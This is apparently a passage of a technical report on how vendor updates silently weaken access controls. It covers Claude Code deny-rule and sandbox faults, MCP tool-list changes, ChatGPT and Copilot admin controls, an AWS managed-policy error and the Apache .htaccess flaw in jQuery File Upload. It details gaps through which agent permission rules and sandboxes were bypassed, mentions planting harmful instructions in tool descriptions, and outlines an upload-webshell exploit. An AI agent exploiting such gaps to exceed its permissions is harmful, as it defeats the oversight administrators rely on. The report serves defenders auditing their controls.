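| 2.1.110 | Deny rules apply to a call after a hook has rewritten it | hook overrode it |
| 2.1.113 | The client asks before it runs a command outside the sandbox | agent's request overrode it |
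| 2.1.162 | A rule for a website applies even if the client trusts that site by default | built-in list overrode it |
| 2.1.162 | File rules work with the usual ways of writing Windows paths | matched too little |
| 2.1.163 | A deny rule for a home folder also covers shell commands | matched too little |
| 2.1.163 | An organisation's rules apply in every session | loaded too late |

The two link faults have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code before version 2.1.7 did not strictly apply deny rules when the agent followed such a link, so the agent could read files that the customer had explicitly blocked. The advisory rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10, or "high", entirely because of the loss of confidentiality, as the fault did not let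 the agent change protected files.

Anthropic had already fixed a fault of this kind in version 1.0.120, but GitLab lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected by the later fault. If that range is accurate, the first fix covered only some of the ways a link can lead to a closed file. If it isn't, the first fix may have worked until a later release undid it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happened by reading the code, because Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* found no 1.x version in Anthropic's public repository.

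### Rules that the client skips

Version 2.1.101 fixed a bug involving hooks, which a customer attaches to named events in a session. Before the fix, if `settings.json` contained an event name that the client did not recognise, even because of a spelling mistake, the client ignored the entire file, including its deny rules.

Mixed versions within a team could have the same effect. Version 2.1.83, released in March 2026, introduced the `CwdChanged` event, according to Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.83* (2026). Suppose one developer updated and added a hook for this event to the project's shared file. Based on Anthropic's description of the fault, a colleague with an older client would have lost every rule in that file, even though neither had changed the rules.

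A client can also skip a correct file because it no longer reads the folder that contains it. Shortly after version 2.1.74, Anthropic removed support for the old managed settings folder on Windows. If an organisation still kept its policy there, the client would have ignored it. Anthropic did label this a breaking change and named the new folder.

Since 26 October 2026, each startup warning about a permission rule in a settings file has appeared only once per user unless the rule changes (Anthropic, 2026). This reduces clutter, but a developer who overlooks the warning gets no reminder that the rule needs attention.

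Anthropic took a stricter approach with the Claude apps gateway, a server through which an organisation can route its developers' sessions. The gateway used to give a warning but still start if a policy for the desktop app contained a key that the app could not use from a gateway. Since 14 October, it has instead refused to start and named the key.

### Rules that match fewer or more actions

Some changes in matching are deliberate. An organisation can give its developers a list of MCP servers and filter it with a separate allowlist. On 20 October, Anthropic stopped applying the allowlist to some servers that run on the developer's own machine, depending on how their entries use variables. Such a server would load after the upgrade even if the allowlist had previously blocked it, and Anthropic told administrators to put it on the deny list instead. Two weeks later, Anthropic changed the deny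 list so that an entry for a web address also blocks Anthropic-provided servers that connect to that address.

Microsoft changed how the policies at issue in CW1226324 are enforced. According to Microsoft's *MC1234661*, existing DLP rules for Copilot would also cover labelled files on local drives and in any other storage from which Office programs can open files. The service behind Copilot used to look up a file's label itself, but now the Office program supplies it. The wider coverage is on by default wherever a relevant rule exists, so administrators do not have to edit their policies. Copilot may therefore refuse to summarise a file that it summarised the week before.

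A shell rule covers only the variants of a command that the client recognises, so some gaps in matching are not faults. The vendor can update the client to recognise more variants. On 9 November, for example, Anthropic gave the copy and move commands the same path checks whether the agent calls them by name alone or by full path.

### Rules that load late or lose to another layer

Before version 2.1.163, released in June 2026, Claude Code sometimes fetched an organisation's managed rules during startup but did not apply them for the rest of the session. This could happen when the client started in a new configuration directory (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates*). A developer's usual machine would rarely have had a new directory after the first day, but automated jobs that start in a fresh container may have had one every time.

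Later entries suggest that the timing of settings remained a concern. On 31 October, Anthropic removed an approval prompt that developers on Team and Enterprise accounts could see before settings fetched from its servers took effect. On 3 November it added two notices to its desktop app, one for sessions in which the organisation's remote settings have not loaded and one for when they load, so a session can evidently start without them.

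In version 2.1.74, Anthropic fixed a fault in which layer of rules takes priority. An organisation's ask rule should produce a prompt whatever the user has allowed, but before the fix, a user's allow rule could suppress that prompt. A skill, which is a package of instructions for the agent that can include its own list of approved tools, could also suppress it. Answering "don't ask again" normally saves an allow rule, so some developers may have turned off their organisation's prompt without meaning to.

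Claude Code also has a documented managed setting that lets an organisation make it ignore all permission rules in user, project and local files. According to Anthropic's wording, this includes a developer's own deny rules, which no other layer can otherwise override. Before turning the setting on to remove careless allow rules, administrators should check whether any team's deny rules need to move into the managed file.

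Microsoft has had similar problems in the programs people use to access Copilot. In 2025, classic Outlook showed Copilot Chat to some US government customers whose administrators had removed the licence or blocked the app. The separate web search policy still applied, and users whose administrators had blocked web searches could get errors, according to Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users*. Microsoft released a fix in its July 2025 builds, along with a server update.

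A fault in November 2025 looked similar but was less serious. Teams and Exchange Online could show Copilot agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint even when the administrator had disabled the Frontier setting that controls them. Users who tried to open one got an error message, according to Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), so the restriction still worked. An administrator who sees a disabled feature in a menu therefore has to try it before concluding that the policy has failed.

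### Regressions and older faults

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Vendors do not always say whether a fault they repaired was a regression or had been there from the start. In its entries for versions 2.1.101 to 2.1.114, Anthropic labels several ordinary bugs as regressions and names the version that caused each one. For example, it traces a bug that stopped a login box from accepting pasted text to 2.1.105. None of the permission repairs in those entries has such a label. Ishikawa traces one fault repaired in 2.1.163 to version 2.1.154, but it concerned a folder for temporary files, not a permission rule.

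CVE-2026-25724 is the most likely to be an old fault, because its advisory covers every version before the fix. Anthropic named the version that fixed each of the other two faults, managed rules that loaded too late and ask rules that users could override, but not the version that introduced it. An organisation that wants to know which past sessions ran without its rules therefore has to treat every session before the fix as suspect. Whether a fault is old or recent also matters when choosing a version, since staying on an older release avoids a recent regression but prolongs exposure to an old fault.

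The published record has other gaps. Version 2.1.165 came out the day after the fix to managed rules, and its entire entry is "Bug fixes and reliability improvements". Anthropic used the same wording for releases on 18 and 22 October. By then its changelog page listed changes by date instead of version number, which makes it harder to match an entry to the version installed on a particular machine.

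### Failing open and failing closed

A control may also fail to start. Software fails open if it keeps running without the control, and fails closed if it stops.

By default, if a customer has enabled Claude Code's sandbox but it cannot start, the client runs commands outside it, which Anthropic calls "the unsandboxed fallback". The permission rules still apply, but if a command gets past them, the operating system no longer enforces the sandbox's limits on it. Version 2.1.83 added the setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which, according to the Claude Code Changelog, makes the client exit with an error if the sandbox cannot start.

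If an update to the client or the operating system breaks the sandbox on a common type of machine, failing closed means that every developer with the setting on has to stop work until someone fixes the sandbox. The fallback may be tolerable for a day if the developer reads each prompt. For an unattended agent, an error is usually better because nobody is there to notice that the sandbox is gone.

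In October, Anthropic made the fallback somewhat stricter. Customers can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. When the sandbox is enabled but cannot run, those commands now need permission before writing to paths on the sandbox's write list, and the client does not allow the fallback for those paths.

Anthropic has since added a similar choice for applications built on Claude Code's Agent SDK. These applications can register a function to inspect the agent's actions. Previously, if that function failed, the action went ahead. Since 3 November, developers can set `onFailure: "block"` to stop the action instead.

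Another change, by contrast, made enforcement less strict. Cloud sessions that users start from the web, desktop and mobile apps used to fail if their setup script ended with an error, but since late October they start anyway. This is convenient if the script only installs a code library. If it installs a monitoring program or a network filter, however, the agent may now run without it.

Failing closed also depends on the software detecting that the control is missing, which no setting can guarantee. When Copilot read labelled emails, its DLP policy was present and working in other folders. When Claude Code followed a link to a blocked file, the deny rule had loaded correctly. Neither program encountered an error, so a setting like `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` would not have helped.

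### Rules that become too strict

An update can also make a rule block more than the customer wants. Ishikawa found no breaking changes noted for versions 2.1.162 to 2.1.165, but warned that operations that used to pass might now trigger a prompt or fail because the client applied existing rules more fully. Companies whose scripts relied on the earlier, incomplete enforcement would have experienced the fix as a breaking change.

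On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that asked for confirmation before the agent used a web or shell tool to send the user's account email address over the network. The check stopped scheduled runs because nobody was there to answer. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed it to shell commands that both contain the address and set a User-Agent, the text that identifies a program to a website. The client now refuses those commands without asking and allows the others.

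Hooks have had the same problem. Before version 2.1.163, a hook meant to run only for certain shell commands could run for any command that contained a variable or a nested command. A blocking hook could therefore block unrelated work.

A control that is enforced too strictly can disable another. Organisations can restrict Claude Code to managed hooks, and they can make particular plugins compulsory for all users. Before version 2.1.101, the first setting also blocked the compulsory plugins' hooks, so an organisation that used both to tighten its policy could have lost the checks those plugins performed. Anthropic changed the client in that version so that these hooks run.

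When a rule interrupts work, the quickest fix is to delete it. Suppose a developer has a deny rule for a folder in her home directory, and her build script has always read one harmless file there. After 2.1.163, the rule also covers the shell command, and the build fails. Deleting the rule makes the build work again, but it also lets the agent open everything else in the folder. Adding an allow rule for the one file won't help, because deny rules override allow rules in Claude Code. She has to move the file out of the folder or narrow the deny rule to the contents she wants to protect.

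Vendors can reduce the temptation by removing prompts that add no protection. In April, for example, Anthropic stopped prompting for read-only commands with wildcards in their file names and for commands that changed to the current folder. It also added a tool, `/less-permission-prompts`, that searches past sessions for common read-only commands and proposes allow rules for them. A short list of these rules permits less than a rule that allows a whole interpreter, provided that somebody reads the proposals before accepting them.

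## Updates that add tools, endpoints and data destinations

A customer's rules can cover everything an agent does when she writes them but have gaps a month later, because updates have added functions the rules don't mention. Whether the agent can use those functions depends mostly on whether she listed what it may do or what it may not do.

Let A_v be the set of actions available in version v. Under a deny list D, the agent may do everything in A_v except what D names, written A_v ∖ D. Under an allow list L, it may do only what is in both sets, A_v ∩ L. Suppose the next version adds a set of new actions N and removes nothing:

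- Deny list: (A_v ∪ N) ∖ D = (A_v ∖ D) ∪ (N ∖ D)
- Allow list: (A_v ∪ N) ∩ L = (A_v ∩ L) ∪ (N ∩ L)

The customer wrote the allow list and the deny list before the update added new actions. If the lists contain only exact names, they normally include none of the new actions, so the agent can use all of them under the deny list and none under the allow list. A wildcard, such as the `*` in `get_*`, makes one rule match many names. An allow list with wildcards therefore also permits any new action whose name matches, and a deny list with wildcards blocks any new action whose name matches.

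In Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` mode works much like a deny list and `dontAsk` mode works much like an allow list. Manual mode is in between because it prompts the user for approval.

### A server that gains a write tool

Suppose a company has an MCP server called `tickets` for its support records. The server has four read-only tools: `get_ticket`, `get_comments`, `get_history` and `get_customer`. An update adds a fifth, `update_ticket`, which can edit or close a ticket. The table shows what four sets of rules would permit in Claude Code, based on Anthropic's documentation.

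| Rules | Tools that run before the update | Tools that run after it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny `mcp__tickets__get_customer`, in `bypassPermissions` mode | three read tools | three read tools and `update_ticket` |
| Allow the other three read tools by exact name, in `dontAsk` mode | three read tools | the same three |
| Allow `mcp__tickets__*`, in `dontAsk` mode | four read tools | four read tools and `update_ticket` |
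| Allow `mcp__tickets__get_*`, in `dontAsk` mode | four read tools | the same four |

In Manual mode, the agent's first attempt to use `update_ticket` would trigger an approval prompt under every set of rules except `mcp__tickets__*`, which approves the call in advance.

The `get_*` rule gives the right result only because the server's developer chose a different prefix for the write tool. A tool called `get_ticket_and_mark_read` would match the rule and still change data.

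Deny rules that use exact names can also stop working after an update. If the developer renames `get_customer` to `get_contact`, a rule that denies `get_customer` no longer matches anything, and the agent can open customer records. Claude Code normally warns at startup about a deny rule for an unknown tool, but not if the name contains an underscore, as every MCP tool name does. With an allow list of exact names, the same rename would only block a tool that used to work.

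An allow rule that names an exact tool also covers any function that an update later adds to that tool under the same name. If `get_ticket` gains an optional input that emails a copy of the ticket to any address, the old rule still approves the call, because it matches the tool's name and ignores the inputs. Claude Code skips MCP rules in a settings file if they have parentheses, so the customer can't limit inputs there, but she can pass a deny rule for a particular input on the command line.

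Anthropic's client accepts a wildcard in an MCP allow rule only if the rule names one server in full, so it ignores an allow rule such as `mcp__*`. As a deny rule, `mcp__*` blocks every MCP server, including any that the customer adds later. The customer can't then make an exception for one server, because no allow rule overrides a deny rule.

A vendor can also extend old rules to a new tool. In Cowork, a type of session in Anthropic's desktop app, the agent runs shell commands through `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of `Bash`. Anthropic applies a deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool to the Cowork tool, but does not carry over allow rules. This is cautious, since customers have to grant permission again for the new tool. Anthropic describes this carryover only for deny rules that cover the whole tool, so a team that denies `Bash(git push *)` should test whether Cowork blocks a push.

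### How servers announce tools and what users approve

An agent client sends a server a `tools/list` request to find out which tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description that the model can use when choosing tools, and a schema defining the tool's inputs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, this list may change over time and may depend on the caller's credentials. An administrator who reviews a server with a read-only account may therefore miss write tools that the server offers to other users.

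A server can notify only subscribed clients when its tool list changes. The notification doesn't identify the change, so the client has to request the whole list again and compare it with the old one. The specification also requires each list to carry a lifetime, which is five minutes in its example. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* allows a server to rely on the lifetime alone, so a client may not learn of a new tool until its copy of the list expires.

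The Model Context Protocol specification is much less strict about approval. It recommends, using the word "SHOULD", that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation. The chapter on tools does not require a client to keep a record of the definitions a user approved or to ask again when one changes. It does require clients to distrust a server's own labels for how its tools behave unless they trust the server, so a label that presents `update_ticket` as harmless is weak evidence that it is.

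Claude Code's approval rules match tools by name. According to Anthropic, when a server sends a change notification, Claude Code refreshes that server's tools without reconnecting. If the customer has allowed `mcp__tickets__*`, a newly added `update_ticket` tool could therefore run without a prompt, even in a session that began before the server's update.

Users have reported that coding agents can keep an old tool list after a server changes its tools. *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a post on the forum of Cursor, another coding agent, describes a test in which calling a server's only tool made the server add a second one and send the notification. Cursor's command-line client did not offer the second tool until the user restarted the session. The user reported the same fault in Claude Code, contrary to Anthropic's documentation. In another thread, *MCP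 server regression*, a reply says that Cursor stores the tool list on purpose but that a known bug can keep the old list in place after a reconnection. The reply recommends sending the notification to force a refresh, so Cursor's products or versions may differ in whether they act on it.

The delay also varies between products. According to Zapier's *tools missing in client*, Claude Desktop refreshes its tool list within a few hours, Cursor and VS Code need a reload, and Slack's assistant can keep an old list for up to 24 hours. An administrator who checks one client after a server update may see four tools while a colleague's client already offers five.

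Once an administrator approves a custom MCP server for a workspace, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of the server's tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. If the server's developer adds a tool such as `update_ticket`, users don't get it until an administrator refreshes the list and publishes the update. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new tools are off by default, and ChatGPT shows how existing tools have changed by comparing the old and new versions.

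Administrators can loosen this for apps that support it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that can enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable them all. Enabling all of them has the same effect as a wildcard allow rule. The option for read actions resembles a `get_*` rule, but it depends on how ChatGPT classifies an action rather than on the action's name.

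An app can gain functions after an organisation has approved it. For example, OpenAI moved the actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its Google Drive app and stopped listing the three separate apps. The combined actions are off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enables them, but on by default for Business customers. Administrators of a Business workspace that had allowed Drive but blocked the separate Sheets app should therefore check which actions Drive now offers. A Google Workspace administrator may also have to approve the wider access before anyone can use the new actions.

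A frozen copy preserves the tool's definition but not the code on the server. The developer can change what `get_ticket` does, or where it sends data, without altering its name, description or inputs. tianpan.co, an engineering blog, gives the hypothetical example of a status field that once described processing and now describes billing. A program that checks only the schema would find no difference, so approving a definition can't replace testing the tool.

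### New hosts and new endpoints

Rules about tools may not control where data goes. For example, since version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a bare `WebFetch` deny rule no longer blocks artifacts on claude.ai, so the update reopened a host that the rule had closed. According to Anthropic, customers can close it again by denying either `WebFetch(domain:claude.ai)` or the Artifact tool itself. Only the `domain:` form also adds the host to the sandbox's list of denied domains. Without such a network limit, the agent may still reach a website through a shell program such as `curl`.

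File tools can also contact other computers. On Windows, opening a path such as `\\server\share\file` can send the user's Windows credentials to that server. Since version 2.1.292, Claude Code has shown a permission prompt before such reads even if the customer has allowed the whole `Read` tool. A customer who allowed `Read` with local files in mind probably didn't mean to approve a network connection.

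An update can also give more systems access to data that still goes to the same server. The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server mark a tool's input to be copied into an HTTP header, the part of a web request that carries routing information. Load balancers and proxies along the way can then read the value without unpacking the message. If an update to the `tickets` server marked a customer's email address this way, those systems could read it and perhaps store it in their logs. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords or personal data, but if they did, an allow rule for the tool would still match.

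Some new destinations aren't visible from the customer's network. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot, customers' computers presumably still sent documents to Microsoft, which then passed content on, so a firewall in the customer's office would have had no new host to block.

Updates can also add endpoints at which a server accepts requests. The July revision requires every MCP server to answer a new request, `server/discover`, with its identity, capabilities and supported versions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. The revision also replaces the HTTP GET endpoint for change notifications with a `subscriptions/listen` request, which clients send by POST, the HTTP method they already use for tool calls.

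A company might block GET requests at the gateway in front of its servers to stop clients from holding connections open. After the upgrade, clients open those connections by POST, so the rule has no effect. A gateway that permits only `tools/list` and `tools/call` would refuse both new requests. Refusing `server/discover` may do little harm, since clients don't have to send it. Refusing `subscriptions/listen` stops the change notifications, so clients could keep using an old tool list until it expires. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), HTTP requests now carry the method and tool name in headers, which lets a gateway or network proxy apply its own exact allow list.

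Both new requests use the server's existing address. If an update made an agent server listen at a second address, such as another port, requests to that address could bypass the gateway, whose rules apply only to traffic that passes through it. A firewall that allows only listed incoming connections would block the new port, but one that blocks only listed ports would leave it open.

### How broad real rules are

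UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public repositories on GitHub. Each was a `settings.local.json`, a developer's personal file for one project. UpGuard counted how often particular permissions appeared:

| What the rule allows | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `find`, which searches for files, with any options | 29.0% |
| `rm`, which deletes files, with any options | 22.2% |
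| `curl`, which transfers data over the network, with any address | 21.3% |
| `git push` to any repository | 19.7% |
| Any Python program | 14.5% |
| Any JavaScript program run through Node | 14.4% |
| Any command through a new Bash shell | 2.6% |

Broad allow rules were common in these files, but only about 200 of the files (1.1%) contained any deny rule.

Broad permission rules allow more as the underlying programs change. A rule that allows all uses of `curl` also allows options added in later `curl` updates, whether or not Anthropic releases a new client. A rule that allows any Python program also allows the use of every library that the project installs later.

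UpGuard's percentages describe a large set of public files and are not a reliable estimate of the share of Claude Code users with broad rules. Developers usually keep this file out of shared repositories, so UpGuard could study only the files that people had published, perhaps by oversight. These people may be less careful than other users. The sample excluded companies' private repositories, managed settings and users' own settings files that apply to all their projects, so some developers without a deny rule in the published file may have had one elsewhere. UpGuard also counts each file as one user, although one person can publish several.

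Still, the general finding is plausible. Anthropic's figures for active users in June 2026, which did not depend on who had published a file, also showed that many had allowed a whole programming language.

The entry for `find` also shows that a file's meaning can change over time. UpGuard considered `find` dangerous because one of its options runs other programs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a general allow rule for `find` no longer approves that option, so a developer who has kept the same line since January now has a narrower permission than UpGuard described.

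### The same problem in AWS

Before AI agents existed, cloud administrators already dealt with permissions that grew when a service was updated. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy lists the actions that a person or program may take, such as `s3:GetObject`, which retrieves a file from the storage service S3. A policy that allows `s3:*` permits every S3 action, including any that Amazon adds later, without an edit to the policy. Spectral's *Ensure AWS IAM managed policies do not have 'getObject' or full S3* describes an automated check that flags policies written by AWS if they allow either `s3:*` or `s3:GetObject`, since both can expose stored data.

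An exact list can also grow if the vendor maintains it. AWS writes a policy called AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy for its automated support systems. According to AWS (2021), a new version of the policy added `s3:GetObject` by mistake. This gave the support systems permission to read customers' stored files from 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until 08:23 the next morning.

Customers could not refuse the change. JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* explains that AWS creates the support role automatically with every account. JupiterOne's security team, itself an affected customer, called the change dangerous and impossible to defend against. Check Point's *Leave It to The Machine* adds that customers can't edit, detach or delete the policy, and that AWS restored version 19 for everyone within ten hours.

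AWS stated that nobody could have used the permission, because only a few of its support systems can take on the role and those systems have no function for opening S3 files. Outsiders can't inspect those systems, but AWS pointed to access logs that record reads of stored files. If its account is right, the policy allowed the action, and customers were protected because the software had no function to perform it. An update to the support systems could have removed that protection without another policy change.

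AWS also promised more safeguards against such mistakes. It publishes changes to the policy, and its documentation lists another update on 26 October 2026. Customers who want to know what the support role is allowed to do therefore have to keep checking.

Claude Code has a comparable list of shell commands that Anthropic considers read-only, such as `ls` and `grep`, which the client normally runs without a prompt. Customers can't edit the list, and an update can extend it. But they can override it for any command with an ask or deny rule, a defence that AWS customers lacked.

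### The cost of exact allow lists

An exact allow list blocks useful new functions as well as dangerous ones. In ChatGPT, if a server changes a tool in a way incompatible with the frozen copy, calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the copy. OpenAI acknowledges that the error message doesn't suggest an update and that ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator. A team may therefore think the server is broken when an administrator only needs to review the change.

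Developers on OpenAI's forum have complained about how ChatGPT handles app updates. In *MCP App updates / notification*, Shay-NoodleSeed asked for ChatGPT to prompt users to reconnect after an app changes, and a reply called the lack of such prompts a known limitation. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had changed one tool's description after OpenAI approved the plugin. The new text did not appear even after a reinstallation, because ChatGPT was still using the reviewed copy. Using the reviewed copy would also stop a developer from adding harmful instructions for the model to a description after approval.

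When exact rules interrupt work, people can end the interruptions by writing broader ones. Claude Code makes this easy. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to run `npm test`, and the option not to ask again saves a rule for `npm test *`, which also covers the command with any further options. UpGuard blames "permission fatigue" for rules that developers accept once and never remove. But the files it studied show only which rules people had, not why, and some developers may have chosen broad rules from the start. OpenAI tells administrators not to widen permissions or enable unwanted actions just to make a missing control appear in the console, so it evidently expects them to face similar pressure.

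Allowing tools by name is less work when an unlisted action leads to a question instead of a refusal. A developer in Manual mode can allow the four read tools by name and decide about `update_ticket` when the agent first requests it. An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so each new tool needs a review before the agent can use it. That review is easier if the organisation keeps an inventory of what its agents may do and adds new tools to it. For a server that only reads public documentation, this work may not be worthwhile, and a wildcard is reasonable as long as the server gains no tools that write or send data.

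## How the same failures weakened access controls in other software

Access controls failed in other software before AI agents, also without anyone editing the rules. These older cases are useful because people have had years to work out the causes. In one of the best documented, the Apache web server on many machines ignored a file meant to stop it from running programs uploaded by strangers.

### A security file that the server may ignore

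Apache HTTP Server (Apache) is an open-source program that delivers web pages. Its administrator controls it through a main configuration file. People who can't edit that file, such as customers of a hosting company, can put instructions in a `.htaccess` file in their own web folder. The instructions apply to that folder and every folder below it. According to Apache's documentation, some web applications also come with a `.htaccess` file.

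The administrator sets what `.htaccess` files can do with a directive (a configuration command) called `AllowOverride`. If it is set to `All`, Apache follows any instruction that is legal in a `.htaccess` file. The administrator can also permit only certain categories, such as instructions about passwords. If it is set to `None`, Apache doesn't open the files. A `.htaccess` file can therefore block access only if the main configuration permits the instructions it uses.

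Administrators may choose `None` for speed or security. Otherwise, each time a visitor requests a file in `/www/htdocs/example`, Apache may have to look for `.htaccess` in that folder and the three above it. These files also let users change how the server behaves. Duo, a security company, gives the example of a university server on which one student could override the administrator's ban on running PHP, a common programming language for websites.

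### The new default in Apache 2.3.9

Apache's `AllowOverride` setting used to have two conflicting defaults. The built-in value, which applied if the configuration had no `AllowOverride` line, was `All`, but the configuration file supplied with Apache set it to `None`. In November 2010, the Apache developer Covener removed the conflict with a one-line change, *Make the hardcoded default for AllowOverride match the default config*, which made the built-in value `None` as well from version 2.3.9.

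The supplied file had disabled `.htaccess` for at least ten years by then. Coar (2000), in *Using .htaccess Files with Apache*, explained that it did so for every folder and that administrators enabled the files only where they needed them. Linux distributions did much the same. On Mandriva 2007, a user of Apache 2.2.3 found the server ignoring a `.htaccess` file and called this a "security disaster". The reply in Apache's bug tracker was that the behaviour was documented and went back to the program's origins. Launchpad's *Apace2 default configuration incorrect for allowoverride* shows that Ubuntu's 2008 release "Intrepid" also set `None`, and that an Ubuntu developer defended this as a secure default.

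The effect of the update on an existing server therefore depended on its main configuration:

| Setting that applies to the folder | Up to 2.3.8 | From 2.3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| `AllowOverride All` | follows `.htaccess` | follows `.htaccess` |
| `AllowOverride None` | ignores `.htaccess` | ignores `.htaccess` |
| no `AllowOverride` line | follows `.htaccess` | permits no instructions from it |

Only the last row changed, and it applied to administrators who had deleted the supplied line or written their own configuration without one. This largely answers whether upgrading a server switched off working `.htaccess` files, which Duo left open. Administrators who had written `AllowOverride All` and kept the configuration file would have noticed no difference. Their `.htaccess` files would have stopped working if they moved the website to a freshly installed server and forgot to copy that line.

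Even the servers in the last row may not have failed silently. A user of Apache 2.4.6 reported in a post titled *AllowOverride* that the server silently skipped the file if the configuration set `AllowOverride` to `None`. If the configuration had no `AllowOverride` line, Apache read the file and returned an error because its contents were "not allowed here". If this one report about one version is typical, the new built-in default made pages fail visibly, while the silent failures came from the line that was already in the supplied configuration file.

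Version 2.3.9 belonged to a development series, so most administrators would have encountered the new default in version 2.4. Apache's upgrade notes list it both among the changed settings and under common problems, but they also list dozens of other changes, some of which weaken security while others strengthen it. For example, Apache 2.4 no longer checks lists of revoked certificates unless the administrator adds a new directive, but by default it now refuses to pass requests to another secure server whose certificate has expired.

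Apache's treatment of outdated configuration also varies. An old access rule that starts with `Order` causes an "Invalid command" error if the module that supports it is missing. An old `DefaultType` line normally causes a warning. A `.htaccess` file in a folder set to `None` causes neither, because `None` is meant to save Apache the work of looking for the file. Administrators can check whether Apache reads the file by adding a nonsense word to it and reloading the page. If the page still loads normally, Apache is almost certainly ignoring the file.

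### The plugin that relied on the file

jQuery File Upload is an open-source plugin that lets visitors send files to a website. Its author, the German developer Sebastian Tschan, wrote the part that runs in the browser and later added sample programs for the server, including one in PHP. Such programs need care because a web server may run PHP files instead of merely displaying them. If a visitor can upload a PHP file to a folder where this happens, the visitor can run commands on the server by opening the file's web address.

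Tschan gave his account in a Slashdot comment, *Author of jQuery File Upload here*. He let the sample accept every file type because he used it to test many kinds of upload, and he never ran it on a live website. At first he assumed that developers would configure their servers not to run uploaded scripts. He later added a `.htaccess` file to do this for them, but its first version didn't work on every Apache configuration and had to be fixed.

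Detectify's *jQuery File Upload a tale of three vulnerabilities* (2018) reproduces the `.htaccess` file. One line makes Apache treat everything in the upload folder as ordinary files, so it doesn't run scripts. Others make the browser download the files, except for common image types. Up to version 9.22.0, the `.htaccess` file was the plugin's only protection against harmful uploads. It never worked on Nginx, another popular web server, which doesn't use such files.

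The protection seemed to work because Tschan had enabled `.htaccess` on every Apache server he used for testing. On a server that ignored the file, visitors could still upload pictures and see them on the page. A website owner would have noticed a difference only by uploading a script and trying to run it.

### How Cashdollar traced the flaw

In October 2018, Larry Cashdollar, a security researcher at the internet infrastructure company Akamai, found the plugin by searching a public library of JavaScript packages for words such as "upload". As he describes in Security Boulevard's *Having The Security Rug Pulled Out From Under You*, he then wrote a one-line PHP program that runs any command included in the web address, and uploaded it to his test server without logging in. When he opened the program in a browser with the command `id`, the server returned the identity of the account it was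 running under.

He notified Tschan on 9 October, according to his advisory, *jQuery-File-Upload <= v9.22.0 unauthenticated arbitrary file upload vulnerability* (2018). Tschan couldn't reproduce the attack, so they compared their test configurations by email and soon traced their different results to Apache's handling of `.htaccess`.

Threatpost's *Thousands of Applications Vulnerable to RCE via jQuery File Upload* reports that neither of them had known about the default. Cashdollar then asked security professionals and hackers who had used Apache for about twenty years, and Duo reports that none of them knew either. That is surprising, since the supplied configuration had said `None` for most of that time. Perhaps they had mainly used servers where someone had already enabled the files.

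Tschan changed the plugin to accept only images by default. On 13 October Cashdollar announced that version 9.22.1 contained the fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2018-9206* lists versions up to 9.22.0 as vulnerable. But jQuery File Upload's security notice dates the fix to 23 October and lists every version before 9.24.1 as affected. Someone who relied only on the database could have updated to a version that the project considered unsafe.

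Detectify describes a second flaw, which accepting only images did not fix. An attacker gave a file of commands a name ending in `.png` or `.jpg`. The plugin accepted the file and passed it to an image-processing program, which could run the commands. The file satisfied a rule about names, much as an MCP tool can match an allow rule regardless of what the tool does.

The plugin also let anyone list all uploaded files and delete them. Detectify's researcher found users' photos exposed this way on a dating site and on an identity-checking site, where they included photos of passports. Unlike the other two flaws, this behaviour was intended, so website owners had to restrict access to the upload address themselves.

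### Whether the plugin came before Apache's change

According to Threatpost, the flaw arose when Apache disabled a control that the plugin used. That account implies that the plugin already relied on the file and lost its protection in November 2010, which the evidence doesn't show.

The plugin's `.htaccess` protection is probably newer than Apache's change, although the plugin itself may be older. The earliest date for the plugin is 2010. Cashdollar found vulnerable versions going back to that year, and a copy that Orthanc, a medical imaging project, stored in July 2012 has a 2010 copyright notice. Neither source includes a month, so the first release could have come shortly before or after Apache's change. Tschan added the `.htaccess` file after the first PHP sample. He also wrote that he had never checked the default "since version 2.3.9", which suggests that the change was already in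 place when he began relying on the file.

The order matters less than the news reports implied, because the protection had probably never worked on most exposed servers. Even before November 2010, a server with Apache's supplied configuration would have ignored Tschan's file. The update could have removed the protection only on a server that had no `AllowOverride` line and already had the file in place.

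This makes the case a weaker example of a harmful update than it first appears, but a good example of a rule that depends on its environment. In the formula E = f_v(c, d_v, s, e), Tschan wrote c, the rules in the `.htaccess` file. The server's main configuration was part of e, the environment, which he didn't control on other people's machines. If he had repeated his tests after every Apache release with `.htaccess` enabled, he would still have missed the problem. He needed to test on a server with the supplied configuration.

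### Evidence of attacks and the 7,800 forks

ZDNet's *Zero-day in popular jQuery plugin actively exploited for at least three years* reported that attackers had used the flaw to take over web servers. The evidence that attacks went on for that long is indirect. Sophos found instructional videos from 2015 with more than 20,000 views, which prove that the method was public but not that anyone attacked a website with it. Tenable's *jQuery File Upload Plugin Leaves Web Servers Vulnerable* notes that Cashdollar had seen active exploitation from 2016 but gave no indication of its extent. Attacks probably began years before the fix, but none of these accounts gives the number of servers affected.

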